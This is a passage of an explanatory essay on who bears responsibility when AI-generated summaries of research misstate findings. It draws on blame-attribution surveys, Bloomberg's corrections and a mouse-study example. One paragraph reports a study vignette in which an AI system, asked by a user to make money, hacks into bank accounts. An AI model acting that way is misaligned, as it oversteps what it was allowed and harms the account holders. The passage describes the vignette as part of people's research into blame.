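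The public seems to judge much as the theory predicts. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) told 1,802 people in four countries about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. Some participants read that Robin had written the post, and others that a language model had. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation, and participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved on a scale from 0 to 100.

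Using a standard model reduced Robin's credit by 25 points in the United States, 19 in Britain and 12 in China. Blame didn't fall significantly in any of the three, and in Britain it rose by 11 points. A programming error spoiled the comparison in Singapore. When the model had been trained on Robin's writing, credit was not significantly lower than for a post written by hand. One American participant explained, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." But participants could rate only Robin, so the experiment didn't measure how they would have divided the blame between Robin and the company behind the model.

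### Where the machine's blame goes

Many people blame the AI itself when they can. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described a user who asks an AI system to make money, after which the system hacks into bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, the averages were 47 for the AI and 87 for the user. When the developer was added to the story, participants saw the user as less of a cause, but not the AI.

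Someone who asks for a summary is more like the first user, who set a goal and left the method to the system. But these numbers shouldn't be applied to summaries, because leaving out a qualifier looks like a slip, unlike bank robbery, which looks like a decision to do wrong.

An AI can't compensate anyone, so someone else has to take on its share of the blame. To see who that would be, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four fictional cases and divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. More than a third gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI isn't a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

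One participant originally assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. In the new division, without the AI, the participant raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the deployer's to 30%. Transferring the AI's share to the deployer would have given 10% to the victim, 55% to the deployer and 35% to the user. Keeping the three human shares in proportion would have given them about 12%, 47% and 41%, respectively.

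Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". In 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user. That figure includes people who only kept the other shares in proportion, which is reasonable. Once the researchers allowed for this, leakage remained in 27% of the answers.

The case most like a misleading health summary involved a man with kidney problems who followed a weight-loss plan that a friend had got from an AI. On average, participants assigned him 64% of the fault. However, he had ignored a recommendation to see a doctor, and the researchers had written the story so that he was about half at fault and the deployer not at all. The result therefore doesn't show that people generally blame patients for trusting AI. But it suggests that a warning can shift blame onto the person who ignores it, which gives companies a reason to add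 warnings whether or not they prevent harm.

Opinion surveys suggest that if nobody decides in advance who should answer for an error, some of the blame will fall on people who had little control over the text. The surveys can't show who ought to answer for it.

### Five candidates

The table compares the people and organizations that might answer for an error in a summary.

| Candidate | Control over the error | Ability to detect it | Cost of checking | Benefit from the summary |
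|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Shapes its general habits | Can measure error rates | Low per summary, since one test covers many | Fees from publishers and users |
| Publisher or platform | Decides whether the text appears | Can test samples and ask authors | High if it checks every summary | Visitors or subscribers |
| Editor | Depends on time and authority | Good, after reading the paper | Hours for each paper | A salary |
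| Author of the paper | None, unless the publisher asks | Usually the best | Minutes | Perhaps more readers |
| Reader | Only over what to do next | Poor without training | Hours, and access to the paper | Saves time |

One argument for holding the developer responsible is that improving the model affects every summary it writes. A publisher can restore a missing qualifier in a summary, but only the developer can train the model to omit fewer. Nguyen and colleagues also quote a 1944 opinion by a California judge, Justice Traynor, who argued that manufacturers can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public.

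But the developer often doesn't know whether its model is writing for cardiologists or for patients. The publisher also chooses the prompt and temperature, both of which affected how often models overgeneralized in Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment. The developer should therefore answer for tendencies it knew about and didn't disclose or try to reduce. It should also answer for errors when it gives summaries directly to the public through its own chatbot, because it is then in the publisher's position.

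Publishers have more control than developers over whether an error reaches readers. They can also divide the cost with the developer by contract, which a misled reader can't do. Reynolds Journalism Institute's *A robot commits libel. Who is responsible?* compares an algorithm to a can opener. No single person designs a can opener, but the law can still deal with one that injures somebody. The article predicts that the news organization will be held accountable for a falsehood.

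The main objection to making publishers answer for errors is cost. If they had to check every summary, many would stop offering them, which would hurt readers who can't follow an abstract. This is a good argument against requiring review of every summary, but a weak one against answering for errors, because a contact address and a dated correction cost very little. Having too many summaries to track isn't a fair excuse either, since the publisher chose how many to produce.

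Putting an editor's name on a summary gives one person a strong reason to be careful. Fast Company Middle East argues that a byline means "I stand by all these words," and has never meant that one person wrote them all. That works well for journalists who control their own articles. *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), in Columbia Journalism Review, discusses a European journalist who apologized for publishing quotes that an AI had made up. Its writer, who was one of the people misquoted, sees little accountability in blaming a chatbot. The journalist could have checked the quotes with the people concerned. An editor with 60 summaries to approve in a day has no comparable opportunity, and should answer only for errors they had a fair chance to catch under their working conditions.

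A paper's author could usually find an error in the summary fastest, but that doesn't oblige them to look for one. The author didn't ask for the summary and may not know that it exists. If authors had to answer for summaries, a publisher could create unpaid work for thousands of people without their consent. Authors are still responsible for their own papers, so if an abstract claims more than the methods support and the summary repeats the claim, the exaggeration is the author's. An author who approves a summary also shares responsibility for it.

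Only readers decide what to do with the information, and most have heard that AI makes mistakes. It's fair to expect a researcher to read a paper before citing it, but many patients couldn't get hold of the paper or judge it.

### Bloomberg's corrections

Bloomberg News, for example, answers publicly for errors in its AI-written summaries, which it began putting at the top of its articles in January 2025. *Bloomberg Has a Rocky Start With A.I. Summaries* (Price, 2025) quotes a *New York Times* report that Bloomberg had corrected at least three dozen of them by the end of March. One article correctly reported that President Trump would announce car tariffs as soon as that day, but its summary was wrong about when broader tariffs would follow.

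Communications of the ACM's *Bloomberg’s Use of AI Summaries for Articles Leads to Numerous Corrections* reports that Bloomberg added notices to several articles saying their summaries had been wrong. The notices allowed readers who had relied on a wrong date to find out, and outsiders to count the mistakes. Elsevier silently deleted its answer about Williams-Hoffman's measurements, which made both impossible. A publisher that has issued no corrections may have fewer errors than Bloomberg, or it may not be looking for them.

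Bloomberg also claims that 99% of the summaries meet its editorial standards, according to Best of AI's *Bloomberg's AI-Generated News Summaries Had At Least 36 Errors Since January* (2025), a digest of another site's story. The digest doesn't explain how Bloomberg measured this. If 1% fell short and the 36 corrections covered all of them, Bloomberg would have published only 3,600 summaries. If it published more, some substandard summaries went uncorrected, perhaps because their faults were minor.

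A scientific publisher would find Bloomberg's policy harder to copy. Bloomberg employs the reporters who write its articles, so the person best able to spot a mistake is a colleague. A journal has to write to an author at a university, who may not reply. Wrong dates are also easier to recognize than overgeneralizations, so a journal with the same policy might issue fewer corrections even if its summaries were worse.

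### From mice to a patient

Suppose a paper reports that a compound reduced joint inflammation in mice. The publisher adds an automated summary to the paper's web page, and nobody reads it before release. The summary states that the compound "reduces joint inflammation in patients with arthritis". A woman with arthritis reads this, buys the compound as a supplement and stops taking her prescribed drug without asking her doctor. Her joints get worse.

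The principles divide responsibility for this differently.

- If responsibility requires control over the particular sentence, nobody is responsible for it, and Matthias's gap appears. The woman had control over stopping her drug, but she didn't know that the evidence came from mice.
- If control over the release is what counts, the publisher is responsible.
- The author was best able to detect the error and would have seen it in seconds. But the publisher never asked, so the failure is the publisher's.
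- Checking would have been cheap. A simple program could flag any summary that leaves out the word "mice" when the abstract contains it. The publisher could have run such a check on its whole archive, and the developer could have built it into the product.
- If those who benefit should pay, the publisher and the developer share the cost in proportion to what they earn from the summaries. The author owes little or nothing.
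- If blame falls on the nearest human, it falls on the woman, because no editor was involved.

Most of these principles assign most of the responsibility to the publisher and a smaller share to the developer. The woman bears some responsibility for stopping her drug without advice, but less if the summary had no warning.

Different facts would change how responsibility is divided. If the abstract itself never mentioned mice, the author would be responsible for much of the error. An editor who had spent an afternoon with the paper and still approved the sentence would share the blame with the publisher, but one who had eight minutes would deserve very little blame. If the reader had been a doctor who recommended the compound to patients, most of the responsibility for the harm would be the doctor's, because a doctor should know to check the study first. If the woman had got the same sentence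 from a chatbot, the developer would bear the publisher's share of the responsibility.

Shares of fault must add up to 100%, so any fault assigned to the patient who read the page reduces someone else's share. In some American states, a victim who is at least half at fault gets no compensation. But the publisher still has to correct the page, however careless the patient was, because other patients will read it.
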